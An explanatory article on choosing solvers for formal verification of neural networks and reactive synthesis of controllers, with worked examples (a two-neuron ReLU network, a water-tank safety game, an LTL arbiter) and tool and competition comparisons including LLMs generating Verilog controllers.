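# Choosing solvers for formal guarantees on controllers and neural networks

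## What a solver is asked to prove, and the four kinds of solver

A formal guarantee is a proof that a system behaves as specified for every input in a stated set. Hardware designers have used such proofs for decades, and researchers now seek them for neural networks too, especially where a network helps to control an aircraft or a vehicle. Testing can't provide this guarantee when the set is infinite, because each test covers only one input. Writing the proof by hand is practical only for toy systems, so people use solvers, which are programs that take a mathematical question in a fixed format and search for its answer. Most of this work uses four families of solver: SAT and SMT solvers, binary decision diagrams, abstract interpretation, and mixed-integer programming.

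### Checking a system and building one

Verification starts from a finished system. Let f be the function the system computes, X the set of inputs under consideration, and P the property the output should have. The task is to decide whether P(f(x)) holds for every x in X.

A standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its properties, which is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Here X is a box of five intervals and P is a constraint on the output. For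 image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which means that the classifier's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one.

Reactive synthesis constructs a controller from a specification alone, or shows that no controller can meet it. The controller runs forever. At each step, it receives inputs from its environment, meaning everything outside the controller, and produces outputs. Formally, a controller is a function from the history of inputs so far to the next output, and a specification is a set of permitted infinite sequences of inputs and outputs. A controller meets the specification if its behaviour stays in the permitted set for every possible sequence of inputs. A specification is realizable if such a controller exists and unrealizable otherwise.

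Engineers often write the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication bus between two clients. It must never grant the bus to both at once, and it must eventually answer each request with a grant. One controller that meets this specification ignores the requests and grants the bus to each client in turn, which may not be what the designer intended.

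Synthesis requires a program that meets its specification for every sequence of inputs, so a consistent specification is not enough. Vardi's 2018 talk *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis* gives the example of a printer that must eventually print every job and never print two together. A world in which nobody ever submits a job satisfies both requirements, but it is useless as a program because it covers only one sequence of inputs. The literature therefore treats synthesis as a game against an environment that tries to expose an error.

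### What the answers mean

Most verifiers search for a counterexample, an x in X for which P(f(x)) is false. If there is one, the answer is *sat* (satisfiable) and the property is violated. If there is none, the answer is *unsat* and the property is proved. VNN-LIB, the standard query format for network verifiers, accepts only questions about existence, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that whoever writes the specification must therefore negate the property by hand. This step can introduce mistakes.

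A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "proved" or "violated" and never "unknown". Neither implies the other, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound and one that always returned "proved" would be complete.

Many practical tools guarantee only soundness. They compute a region that contains every possible output but may be larger than necessary, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. If the whole region satisfies P, the property holds. If part of it violates P, the result is "unknown", because that part may contain no real output. A complete verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases until it reaches a definite answer or runs out of time. Timeouts are common enough to matter,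 so a complete verifier with a one-hour limit can also finish without an answer.

A counterexample requires less trust in the solver than an unsat answer, because anyone can confirm it by running it through the system. An unsat answer comes with nothing to check unless the solver also produces a record of its reasoning.

### A network with two neurons

One small network will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and it computes

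z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The question is whether y is always at most 2.5. In the notation above, X is the square of allowed inputs and P is the condition y ≤ 2.5.

Over X, z1 and z2 can each take any value from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, meaning that the input to each ReLU can be positive or negative. This gives four cases, and y is a linear function in each.

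| z1 | z2 | y | Range of y in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, which occurs whenever x1 = 1, and the minimum is 0, which occurs at the origin among other points. The property holds by a margin of 0.5, so the correct answer is unsat. If the limit were 1.5, the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample, since it gives y = 2.

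Four cases are easy to check by hand, but a network with n unstable neurons can have up to 2^n cases. The solver families differ largely in how they avoid checking every one.

### The four families

A SAT solver takes a question written as a formula over true/false variables and either finds an assignment that makes the formula true or proves that none exists. Digital circuits fit this format directly, but real-valued quantities do not. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver with a procedure for a theory such as linear arithmetic, so the formula can contain inequalities between real numbers. For the small network, the formula would list the input ranges, the two sums, the two ReLU rules and the condition y > 2.5. The method is complete for such questions, and a sat answer comes with a concrete counterexample.

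A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that stores a Boolean function compactly by sharing equal sub-functions under a fixed order of variables. It can also represent a set of states, by storing the function that is true for exactly the members of the set, and a small diagram can represent a very large set. BDD software computes with whole sets at once, for example to take their union or to find all the states from which one step leads into a given set. This suits synthesis, where a controller needs a response for every state it might reach. The weakness of BDDs is that their performance "notoriously" depends on the variable order, according to *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026), which describes a current synthesis tool. Real-valued inputs, like those of the small network, must have their range divided into finitely many pieces before a BDD can represent them.

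Abstract interpretation encloses all the values a system can take in a simple shape, such as one interval per neuron. It then computes how each step of the system changes the shape, and any property that holds for the whole final shape also holds for the system. This gives a bound on y without any search. The method is sound and usually fast, but on its own it is incomplete. If the upper bound for the small network came out above 2.5, we couldn't tell from the bound alone whether y can actually exceed 2.5 or the shape was too loose.

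Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, these variables are 0 or 1 and record whether each unstable neuron is off or on. In the example, the solver finds that the largest possible y is 2, which is below 2.5, so the property holds. Like SMT, MILP is complete, but it also gives the margin by which the property holds, here 0.5.

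Real tools combine these methods, so a user can't always tell from a tool's name which family's strengths and weaknesses it has. SemML uses BDDs to translate formulas and derive circuits, and a SAT solver to shrink the controllers it finds. The network verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual VNN-COMP competition from 2021 to 2024, combines bounds in the style of abstract interpretation with the case splitting of a complete method.

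### How hard the two tasks are

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and a quick method for solving any one of them would yield a quick method for every problem in NP.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued for the result in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced an SMT solver with ReLU built in. Their idea was to disguise a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, as a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation becomes 1 − x. A clause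 with parts a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 0 when all three parts are 0 and exactly 1 otherwise. The ReLU ensures that a clause with two or three true parts still counts only once. The final output adds up the clauses, so with m clauses it reaches m exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula. A quick way to decide whether the output can reach m would be a quick way to solve 3-SAT.

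But a network accepts every real number between 0 and 1, and if all inputs are ½, every clause yields 1, whatever the formula is. Katz and colleagues added a small circuit to force the inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that it lets intermediate values through. Their replacement computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the reduction works if the specification requires this output to be zero for each input. They also filled a gap in the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP, so the theorem still holds.

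Their repair shows that the difficulty comes from deciding whether each ReLU is on or off. Once every ReLU is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The whole problem is also solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit. Other simplifications of the network help much less. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when all weights and biases come from three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number).

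Synthesis from LTL is harder still. It is 2-EXPTIME-complete, a result Vardi credits to Pnueli and Rosner in 1989. In the worst case, the running time grows as an exponential of an exponential in the length of the formula. For scale, 2^(2^10) has 309 digits. Finkbeiner explains that one exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton, and the other from making that automaton deterministic so that the two sides can play a game on it.

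NP-completeness rules out a quick general method only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still described whether P differs from NP as a major unsolved question on 28 November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs the same day, but rumours do not provide an algorithm that a verifier could run. The 2-EXPTIME result shows, without any such assumption, that no algorithm can solve every LTL synthesis problem in polynomial or even singly exponential time.

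Both results concern the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, which makes about 2 × 10^90 combinations of on and off. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of them, because many ReLUs never needed a case split. Earlier dedicated tools had handled a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. However, Katz and colleagues warn that the worst case does occur in practice with the straightforward encoding, which leaves the solver to enumerate cases and works only for very small networks. Good engineering lets a solver handle larger networks before this happens.

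Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) recall in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* that the hardness result led people to regard synthesis as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from attempting it. They then synthesised an arbiter for an industrial bus from a restricted form of LTL, for which the effort grows only with the square of the number of states. Vardi points out that the doubly exponential lower bound also applies to the size of the smallest correct controller, which critics of synthesis tend to miss. For the worst specifications, an engineer working by hand would have to write a controller just as large.

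Unless P equals NP, hardness rules out a network verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every query. Incomplete methods avoid this limit by giving up completeness. Complete methods may take impractically long on some queries, though they would eventually finish each one. Neither theorem predicts which queries will be slow, so a tool's record on similar problems is a better guide than its complexity class.

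### What a chooser has to settle

The choice of solver depends largely on the property to be proved. Cordeiro and colleagues sort network properties into three kinds: geometric ones such as local robustness, domain-specific ones such as the ACAS Xu rules, and "hyper-properties", which must hold for every input, such as robustness everywhere. Standard verifiers accept the first two kinds, but VNN-LIB cannot express hyper-properties without special tooling. Requirements about behaviour over time, such as the requirement that the arbiter eventually grant each request, need different tools.

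The size of the object also matters, and the right measure of size depends on the method. For a complete network verifier, the number of unstable neurons usually predicts difficulty better than the number of weights, so a large network may be easy to check on a tiny region and infeasible on a wide one. Bound-based methods tend to run out of memory first. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons fill about 4 gigabytes before verification begins. For BDDs, the relevant measure is the size of the diagram, which is hard to predict, and for LTL synthesis it is the length and shape of the formula.

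How often the object changes also matters. A proof covers one f, one X and one P, and retraining a network produces a new f that the old proof does not cover. A week of computation may be acceptable for a flight controller that will stay fixed for years, but it is impractical for a model updated weekly unless the solver can reuse part of its earlier work.

The last consideration is how much harm a wrong "proved" could do. The verdict can be wrong because solvers have bugs, and because verifiers commonly reason about a network over the real numbers, while the deployed program uses rounded floating-point arithmetic and sometimes a different implementation. If the verdict only helps to rank candidate networks during training, an occasional error does little harm. If it will be used to justify skipping a flight test, the buyer should ask for a proof certificate, which is a record of the solver's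 reasoning that a small separate program can check.

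## Synthesising a safe controller with binary decision diagrams

Specifications that only forbid things are the easiest to synthesise from. These safety specifications list bad states that must never occur, such as an overflowing tank. An engineer can often turn an "eventually" requirement into a safety requirement by replacing "eventually" with a deadline. If the arbiter must grant every request within five steps, for example, a missed deadline is a bad state. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (Bloem, Egly et al., 2016) states that safety properties often make up the bulk of a specification.

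### The safety game

Synthesis from a safety specification is a game that the controller wins if the system never enters a bad state. The solver starts with the set of all safe states and removes every state from which the environment can force the system out of the set in one step. It repeats this on the smaller set until a round removes nothing, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many states. The remaining states form the winning region. From each of them, the controller has a move that keeps the system inside the region whatever the environment does, so the system can stay safe forever.

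Take a water tank with level s from 0 to 3 and a pump that is off (p = 0) or on (p = 1). In each step the level becomes s + p − d, where the environment picks the demand d as 0 or 1. The controller chooses the pump setting for the next step, p′, before it sees d. Writing W for the current set, a state (s, p) survives a round if

∃p′ ∀d: (s + p − d, p′) ∈ W

where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all".

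All eight states have a safe level, so W starts with all of them. The first round removes (0, off), where a demand of 1 takes the level to −1, and (3, on), where a demand of 0 takes it to 4. The controller can't prevent either outcome because the pump setting for the current step is already fixed.

The second round checks the other six states against the smaller set. From (2, on), the next level is 2 or 3. If the controller leaves the pump on, the environment can pick d = 0 and reach (3, on), which is no longer in the set. If the controller turns the pump off, the next state is (2, off) or (3, off), and both are still in the set. So (2, on) stays in the set, but its only safe choice is to turn the pump off. The other five states also stay, so the computation stops.

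| State (level, pump) | Possible next levels | Safe pump settings for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| (0, off) | −1 or 0 | none (lost) |
| (0, on) | 0 or 1 | on |
| (1, off) | 0 or 1 | on |
| (1, on) | 1 or 2 | on or off |
| (2, off) | 1 or 2 | on or off |
| (2, on) | 2 or 3 | off |
| (3, off) | 2 or 3 | off |
| (3, on) | 3 or 4 | none (lost) |

Six states are winning. Four of them leave the controller one safe setting, and the other two leave it a free choice.

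If the controller saw d before choosing, the same six states would be winning, but the controller would have more freedom. For example, at (0, on) with d = 0, the next level is 1 and either setting is safe. Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues (2015) explain in *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* that SYNTCOMP, the annual competition for synthesis tools, used this order of moves in its first year.

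### A shield and a circuit from the same table

The table can already serve as a shield for another controller, perhaps an unverified neural network, that proposes a pump setting at each step. The shield looks up the current state, passes the proposal on if the last column lists it, and otherwise substitutes a setting that the column does list. If the tank starts in a winning state, its level then stays between 0 and 3 whatever the controller proposes. The shield rejects only settings that would let the environment reach a lost state. The proof covers only the model, so if the real demand can be 2, or the pump sometimes sticks, the table guarantees nothing about the real tank.

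To get a complete controller instead, the synthesis tool picks one safe setting for each state. Any safe setting is correct, so tools pick settings that make the circuit small. In the tank example, choosing "on" at (1, on) and "off" at (2, off) gives the rule "pump on if the level is 0 or 1". With the level stored as two bits, this rule is the negation of the high bit, so the whole controller is a single inverter.

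### How a BDD stores the game

A table is fine for eight states, but a circuit with 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 states, which a BDD can avoid listing. Let a and b be the high and low bits of the level. The lost states are those in which a, b and p are all 0 or all 1, so the winning region is the function "a, b and p are not all equal". The diagram has a node for a at the top and two nodes for b below it. If a and b differ, the value of p doesn't matter, and the edge goes straight to the leaf "true". If both are 0, the result is p, and if both are 1, it is the opposite of p. Each of these two cases needs its own node for p, so the diagram has five nodes and two leaves.

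Besides sharing equal sub-functions, the diagram skips any node whose two branches lead to the same node. Every function then has exactly one diagram under a fixed variable order, so the program can quickly check whether a round removed anything by testing whether the old and new sets have the same diagram.

BDDs also handle the quantifiers directly. To eliminate "for all d", the program joins the function with d = 0 and the function with d = 1 using "and". To eliminate "there exists p′", it joins the two versions using "or". At (2, on), the setting "on" gives false and true for the two demands, which combine to false. The setting "off" gives true for both, which combine to true. The "or" of these two results is true, so the state is kept. A BDD program performs this calculation for all states at once. Each elimination often shrinks the diagram, but in the worst case it can square the diagram's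 size.

A SAT solver, by contrast, handles only "there exists" questions. That is enough to find a counterexample, but synthesis also needs "for all". Converting that to an ordinary formula means eliminating the "for all" variables, and each elimination replaces the current formula with two copies of it.

### Variable order, and why ordinary networks don't fit

The standard example of how much the variable order matters is

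(x1 and y1) or (x2 and y2) or … or (xn and yn).

With the order x1, y1, x2, y2 and so on, each pair needs two nodes, so the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes including the leaves. If all the x variables come before all the y variables, the diagram needs a separate branch for every combination of x values, because each combination leaves a different function of the y variables. The total is then 2^(n+1) nodes. For n = 10, the first order needs 22 nodes and the second needs 2,048. For n = 30, the counts are 62 and about two billion.

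Finding the best variable order is NP-hard, so BDD programs use heuristics to reorder the variables during the computation. Jacobs and colleagues report that synthesis algorithms without reordering are usually not competitive.

Some functions need a large diagram under every variable order. Randal Bryant, who introduced the modern form of BDDs in 1986, proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bits of the product of two n-bit numbers grows at least as fast as 1.09^n, whatever the order. This is a serious obstacle whenever a model multiplies two varying quantities, such as speed and time.

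The theorem doesn't directly cover an ordinary neural network layer, which multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights, but adding up the products causes a related problem. For example, a neuron with on/off inputs may fire if their weighted sum passes a threshold. After k inputs, a diagram has to distinguish partial sums that could lead to different answers, and with arbitrary real weights there can be 2^k different partial sums. Real-valued inputs make this worse, since each takes many bits, and later layers then combine the results.

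If every weight is +1 or −1, only k + 1 partial sums are possible after k inputs, and a neuron with 100 inputs needs at most 5,050 nodes. This is why BDD work on neural networks has focused on binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only those two values. Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2019) compiled such networks into decision diagrams in *Verifying Binarized Neural Networks by Angluin-Style Learning*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built BDD4BNN, which encodes the network block by block.

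Besides showing whether a property is proved or violated, a BDD lets us count how many states or inputs satisfy it. One pass over the tank's five nodes shows that 6 of 8 states are winning, and BDD4BNN calculates in the same way exactly how many inputs in a region the network misclassifies. These classifiers were small, though, and the approach provides no way to handle networks with ordinary weights.

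### The contest with SAT solvers

SYNTCOMP began in 2014 with 569 safety problems and five tools from five research groups. Bloem and colleagues note that every entry in 2014 and 2015 except their own used BDDs. SAT solvers had by then largely displaced BDDs in checking finished designs. Bloem and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the alternation of "for all" and "there exists", which BDDs can eliminate but a SAT solver can't.

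Their own tool, Demiurge, avoids this by making many small queries to a SAT solver. It looks for a state in the current set and an environment move that might lead out of the set, then checks whether the controller can respond in a way that stays inside. If it can't, the solver identifies which bits of the state were responsible, and Demiurge can then remove every state that shares those bits, which may be millions at once. Partly expanding the quantifiers and ignoring unreachable states each made Demiurge more than ten times faster.

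A parallel version of Demiurge, which ran several methods at once, was about ten times faster than a simple BDD tool and produced circuits about a hundred times smaller. It was only competitive with AbsSynthe, a highly optimised BDD tool, so part of its advantage over the simple tool reflects that tool's weakness. Bloem and colleagues call their approach a complement to BDDs, since it did especially well on certain classes of problem. For a hard safety specification, it makes sense to try both approaches.

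### Tasks that end

Much recent BDD work concerns tasks that finish, such as a robot's delivery round. Engineers specify these in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs. A synthesis tool translates the formula into an automaton, a machine whose state records how much of the task remains, and solves a game on it. The computation reverses that of the safety game. It starts with the set of states in which the task is complete and repeatedly adds states from which the controller can force the system into the set.

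Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017), in *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis*, built the automaton with an existing program, MONA, and solved the game with BDDs in a tool called Syft. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool*, merged automaton construction and game solving by using multi-terminal BDDs, whose leaves can hold any value instead of just true or false. Each automaton state has one diagram, in which the input and output bits determine a path to a leaf that names the next state. Diagrams for different states share nodes. The order of variables also sets the order of play, so if inputs are above outputs, the controller sees the input before it responds. The tool solves the game while it builds the diagrams, so it can stop as soon as it has determined who wins from the first state.

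*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) extends this tool to controllers that cannot observe all their inputs. In its example, i is a visible input, u is a hidden input and o is the output. If u is on at the last step, o must have equalled i at some point. If u is off at the last step, i or o must have been on at some point. A controller that observes u can finish in one step. A controller that doesn't must meet both conditions, and if i is off at the start, it needs two steps, with o off in the first and on in the second. The tool finds strategies that don't depend on the hidden inputs by placing the hidden variables at the bottom of each diagram and replacing each of their nodes with the "and" of its two branches.

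With a limit of 90 seconds per problem, the new tool was 28 to 127 times faster than the better of two older ones on three families of problems designed for hidden inputs. On competition problems in which half the environment's variables were hidden at random, it was 5 to 7,893 times faster, depending on the family. All the tools agreed on every problem they solved. The older tools date from 2020, so part of the speedup comes from six years of engineering. Solving the game during construction accounted for a factor of only 1.2 to 5 in most families, so most of the gain came from the diagrams.

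The same technique works for some specifications of endless runs, called obligations, which combine "never" and "at some point" requirements. In *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) found that at least 262 of the 959 specifications in the SYNTCOMP collection are obligations. In their tests on 494 formulas, the new method was generally the fastest at translating formulas into automata, often by a factor of ten or more. It did worse than the old method on two families of formulas built to require enormous automata.

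BDD tools still fail in two main ways. The first is taking too long to build the automaton, which has to be done before solving the game. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) compares several game-solving algorithms on a binary counter and reports nearly identical times, because building the automaton took up most of the run.

The second is that a diagram grows too large. One of their algorithms has the best theoretical running time, linear in the size of the game, but it requires a single BDD for all the transitions of the system. A decade earlier, Jacobs and colleagues had advised against building such a BDD. When this algorithm timed out, the BDD had typically grown too large. Reducing the number of states doesn't necessarily help. In one test, De Giacomo and colleagues removed about 99% of the states, but the number of bits in the BDD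 encoding fell by only about 12%. Since k bits can encode 2^k states, dividing the number of states by 100 saves at most seven bits.

Both failures appear in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026), which tests a tool on 1,145 specifications that no controller can fully meet. The tool looks for a controller that achieves as many of the objectives as possible. Depending on the variant, it solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of the specifications within 300 seconds each on a laptop. Thirty timed out while it was still building automata. Others timed out on goals such as "any 16 of these 20 objectives", which can be met in 4,845 ways and can produce very large BDDs. The number of objectives alone would not have predicted these timeouts. The problem is much simpler for the solver if the designer can say in advance which 16 objectives matter.

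## Synthesising a controller from temporal logic

Replacing "eventually" with a deadline gives a safety game, but the designer has to pick a number, and a long deadline makes the game larger. Linear temporal logic can express the open-ended requirement directly. In its notation, G stands for "always", F for "eventually" (which includes the present step) and X for "in the next step". With r for a request from the environment and g for a grant from the controller, a small specification is

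G(r → F g)

G(g → X ¬g)

The upper line requires a grant for every request, in the same step or a later one. The lower line forbids grants in two consecutive steps. In each step, the controller reads r before it sets g.

This specification is realizable, because a controller that grants in every other step satisfies both lines whatever the environment does. Small changes can make a specification unrealizable. In an example from Křetínský and colleagues, G(r ↔ X g), the controller must grant exactly when a request came one step earlier, which it can do by remembering one bit. Swapping r and g gives G(g ↔ X r), which requires a grant exactly when a request will come one step later. Many sequences satisfy this formula, but no controller can guarantee it, because the environment can stay silent after every grant and send a request after every step without one. This environment strategy proves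 the specification unrealizable, just as a working controller proves a specification realizable.

### From formula to circuit

Like the LTLf tools, most current LTL tools start by translating the formula into an automaton that tracks what remains to be satisfied. For F g, either g holds now or F g must hold at the next step. Applying rules like this to the example gives three states, plus a "lost" state for runs that break the lower line.

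| State | What remains to be satisfied | Priority | Next state after a grant | Next state without a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the specification | 0 | C | B if there was a request, otherwise A |
| B | the specification and F g | 1 | C | B |
| C | the specification and no grant in this step | 0 | lost | B if there was a request, otherwise A |

The priorities encode "eventually". A parity automaton accepts a run if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. If a run enters B and stays there forever because the controller never grants a request, every later priority is 1, so the automaton rejects the run. A run that keeps returning to A or C has priority 0 infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it. The lost state has priority 1 and no exit, so the automaton rejects any run that reaches it.

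Some specifications need more than two priorities. For example, in "if requests keep coming forever, grants keep coming forever", a step with a grant has priority 0, a step with only a request has 1, and a step with neither has 2.

The automaton must be deterministic, meaning that each step leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may guess, for example, that no more requests will ever come, but a controller can't base its outputs on a guess about the future.

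The tool then solves a game between the environment and the controller, played on the automaton. At each step, the environment picks r, the controller picks g, and the automaton moves. The controller wins if the automaton accepts the resulting run. In the example, the controller must not grant in C, must not wait forever in B, and can grant or not in A. If the controller can win a parity game, it can win with one fixed choice for each state and input, so the solver never has to consider strategies that depend on the longer history. A winning strategy in the example is to grant in B and not in C.

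The last step turns the strategy into a small circuit. If the controller also grants in A, A and B behave identically, since both grant and move to C. Merging them leaves one state that grants and one that doesn't. The controller alternates between the two, so the circuit is one bit of memory that flips at every step. Like the arbiter that gives each client a turn, this controller ignores the requests. A designer who doesn't want unnecessary grants has to add a line that forbids them.

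Building the full automaton is the bottleneck here too, according to *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2024), a report on the 2018–2021 contests. Two of the strongest tools, Strix and SemML, therefore build it piece by piece and stop as soon as one side can force a win within the part built so far.

### Bounded synthesis

Bounded synthesis avoids building the deterministic automaton. The tool fixes a number n and uses a SAT or SMT solver to search for a controller with n states. The unknowns are the entries of the controller's table, which give the output and next state for each state and input. Here sat is the desired result, because it means that such a controller exists.

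With n = 1, the example has no solution. If a request arrives in every step, a one-state controller repeats the same output forever, and both "always grant" and "never grant" violate the specification. With n = 2, the table has eight true/false unknowns, because each of the four combinations of state and input needs one bit for the grant and one for the next state. The solver can return sat, with the alternating controller as a solution.

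The encoding must also include a finite argument that no request waits forever. It requires the solver to assign a number to every controller state in which a request may be waiting, and the number must rise with each further step of waiting. If a request could wait forever, the controller would eventually return to an earlier state with the request still waiting, and that state's number would have to be larger than itself. The alternating controller never keeps a request waiting for more than one step, so suitable numbers are easy to find.

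Some tools limit the amount of waiting instead of the number of states. This produces a safety game, which they can solve with BDDs.

Because the tool tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the first controller it finds has the fewest possible states. But an unsat answer for every n up to 50 doesn't prove that the specification is unrealizable, so some tools search for a winning environment strategy at the same time. The method also works poorly when every correct controller is large, since a controller with 20 bits of memory can have a million states. The best tool in the 2017 competition used bounded synthesis, but Jacobs and colleagues report that tools based on parity games have dominated since 2018.

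### How SemML 2.0 combines the methods

SemML 2.0, released in April 2026, follows the automaton route and uses a different technology at each stage. During translation, it represents the formulas that label the states as BDDs, so it can quickly recognise when two labels are equivalent. It orders the BDD variables by how much fixing each one simplifies the formula. Křetínský and colleagues say this rule played a large part in solving an entire family of multiplexer specifications.

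The tool uses machine learning to choose which part of the automaton to build next. Small models rank the possible moves from each state, using features such as how easy the remaining formula is to satisfy and which player controls the outcome. Another model predicts which player's point of view to explore first. A poor prediction slows synthesis but can't produce a wrong answer, because the game solver still has to establish who wins. The developers trained the models only on synthetic formulas, so the models had not seen the competition problems.

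A SAT solver then shrinks the controller by looking for groups of states that it can merge, as we did with A and B. It has more options for merging because the game solver passes on all the safe choices it found instead of one per state. Strix and ltlsynt, the synthesis tool in the Spot automata library, discard some of these choices before they minimise. Finally, SemML converts the controller into a circuit in four ways, again using BDDs, and returns the smallest circuit.

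Křetínský and colleagues compared the tools on 1,585 specifications from SYNTCOMP 2025, with 30 minutes for each. They separately tested deciding realizability, producing a state machine, and producing a circuit. For unrealizable specifications, the machine or circuit is a winning strategy for the environment. The quality score gives 2 points to the smallest circuit that any of the four tools found and 1 point to a circuit ten times as large.

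| Tool | Realizability decided | State machines | Circuits | Average circuit quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1.82 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 | 1.38 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 1.85 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 1.28 |

These margins are larger than they look, because only about 530 of the specifications could separate the tools. All four solved 924 in under 10 seconds, and none solved another 128. On circuit problems that took at least one tool more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 was on average 2.6 times as fast as Strix and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt. Over the whole set it was slower than both, and about 11 times slower than ltlsynt. This is because it takes a few seconds to start, which matters only to someone who runs thousands of easy queries.

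SemML's developers ran this comparison, and their data include cases where a rival is the better choice. ltlsynt decided 43 specifications that SemML 2.0 could not. Many were arbiters whose entire automaton matters, so partial exploration only adds overhead. Others were "shift" specifications, in which each output copies an input. ltlsynt recognises this pattern in the formula and doesn't build the automaton. Strix produced 19 circuits that SemML 2.0 missed. Running two tools side by side takes little extra effort and can solve specifications that one of them would miss.

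### The competition record

SYNTCOMP offers a more independent comparison. Under the rules that Jacobs and colleagues describe, each tool has an hour per problem, and wrong answers are not allowed. The organisers check every circuit with a model checker, a program that verifies a finished system against a temporal formula. If a circuit is too large to check, they assume it is correct, which had happened only a handful of times.

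Strix won the LTL tracks every year from 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. SemML then won the 2024 realizability tracks, according to *SemML* (Kretinsky, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025), the paper on its first version. ltlsynt won in 2025, although its developers had not updated it since 2024. Křetínský and colleagues attribute the result to new benchmarks that triggered an easily fixed crash in SemML, so the 2025 ranking is weak evidence about which method is better. The SYNT workshop programme (2026) lists a presentation of the 2026 results on 25 July, but no ranking seems to have been published yet.

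### Language models as the search engine

Large language models offer a different way to find a controller. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on all 1,586 specifications from SYNTCOMP 2025, after removing names and comments that might hint at a solution. For each specification, the model had to write either a controller or, if it classified the specification as unrealizable, a winning strategy for the environment, both in Verilog, a standard hardware design language.

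The model checker nuXmv then checked the result against the specification, with a limit of 10 minutes. If nuXmv found a violation, the model received the counterexample and tried again, up to twice. The baselines were the competition results of ltlsynt, which solved 1,297 specifications, and SemML, which solved 1,295.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
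|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5's 1,392 first-attempt solutions consist of 640 controllers and 752 environment strategies, so the model did not depend on one easy type of answer. Reasoning improved the results far more than feedback did. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications without reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering. It solved 911 with an average of about 1,000 tokens, 1,287 with 3,450, and 1,392 with 6,900.

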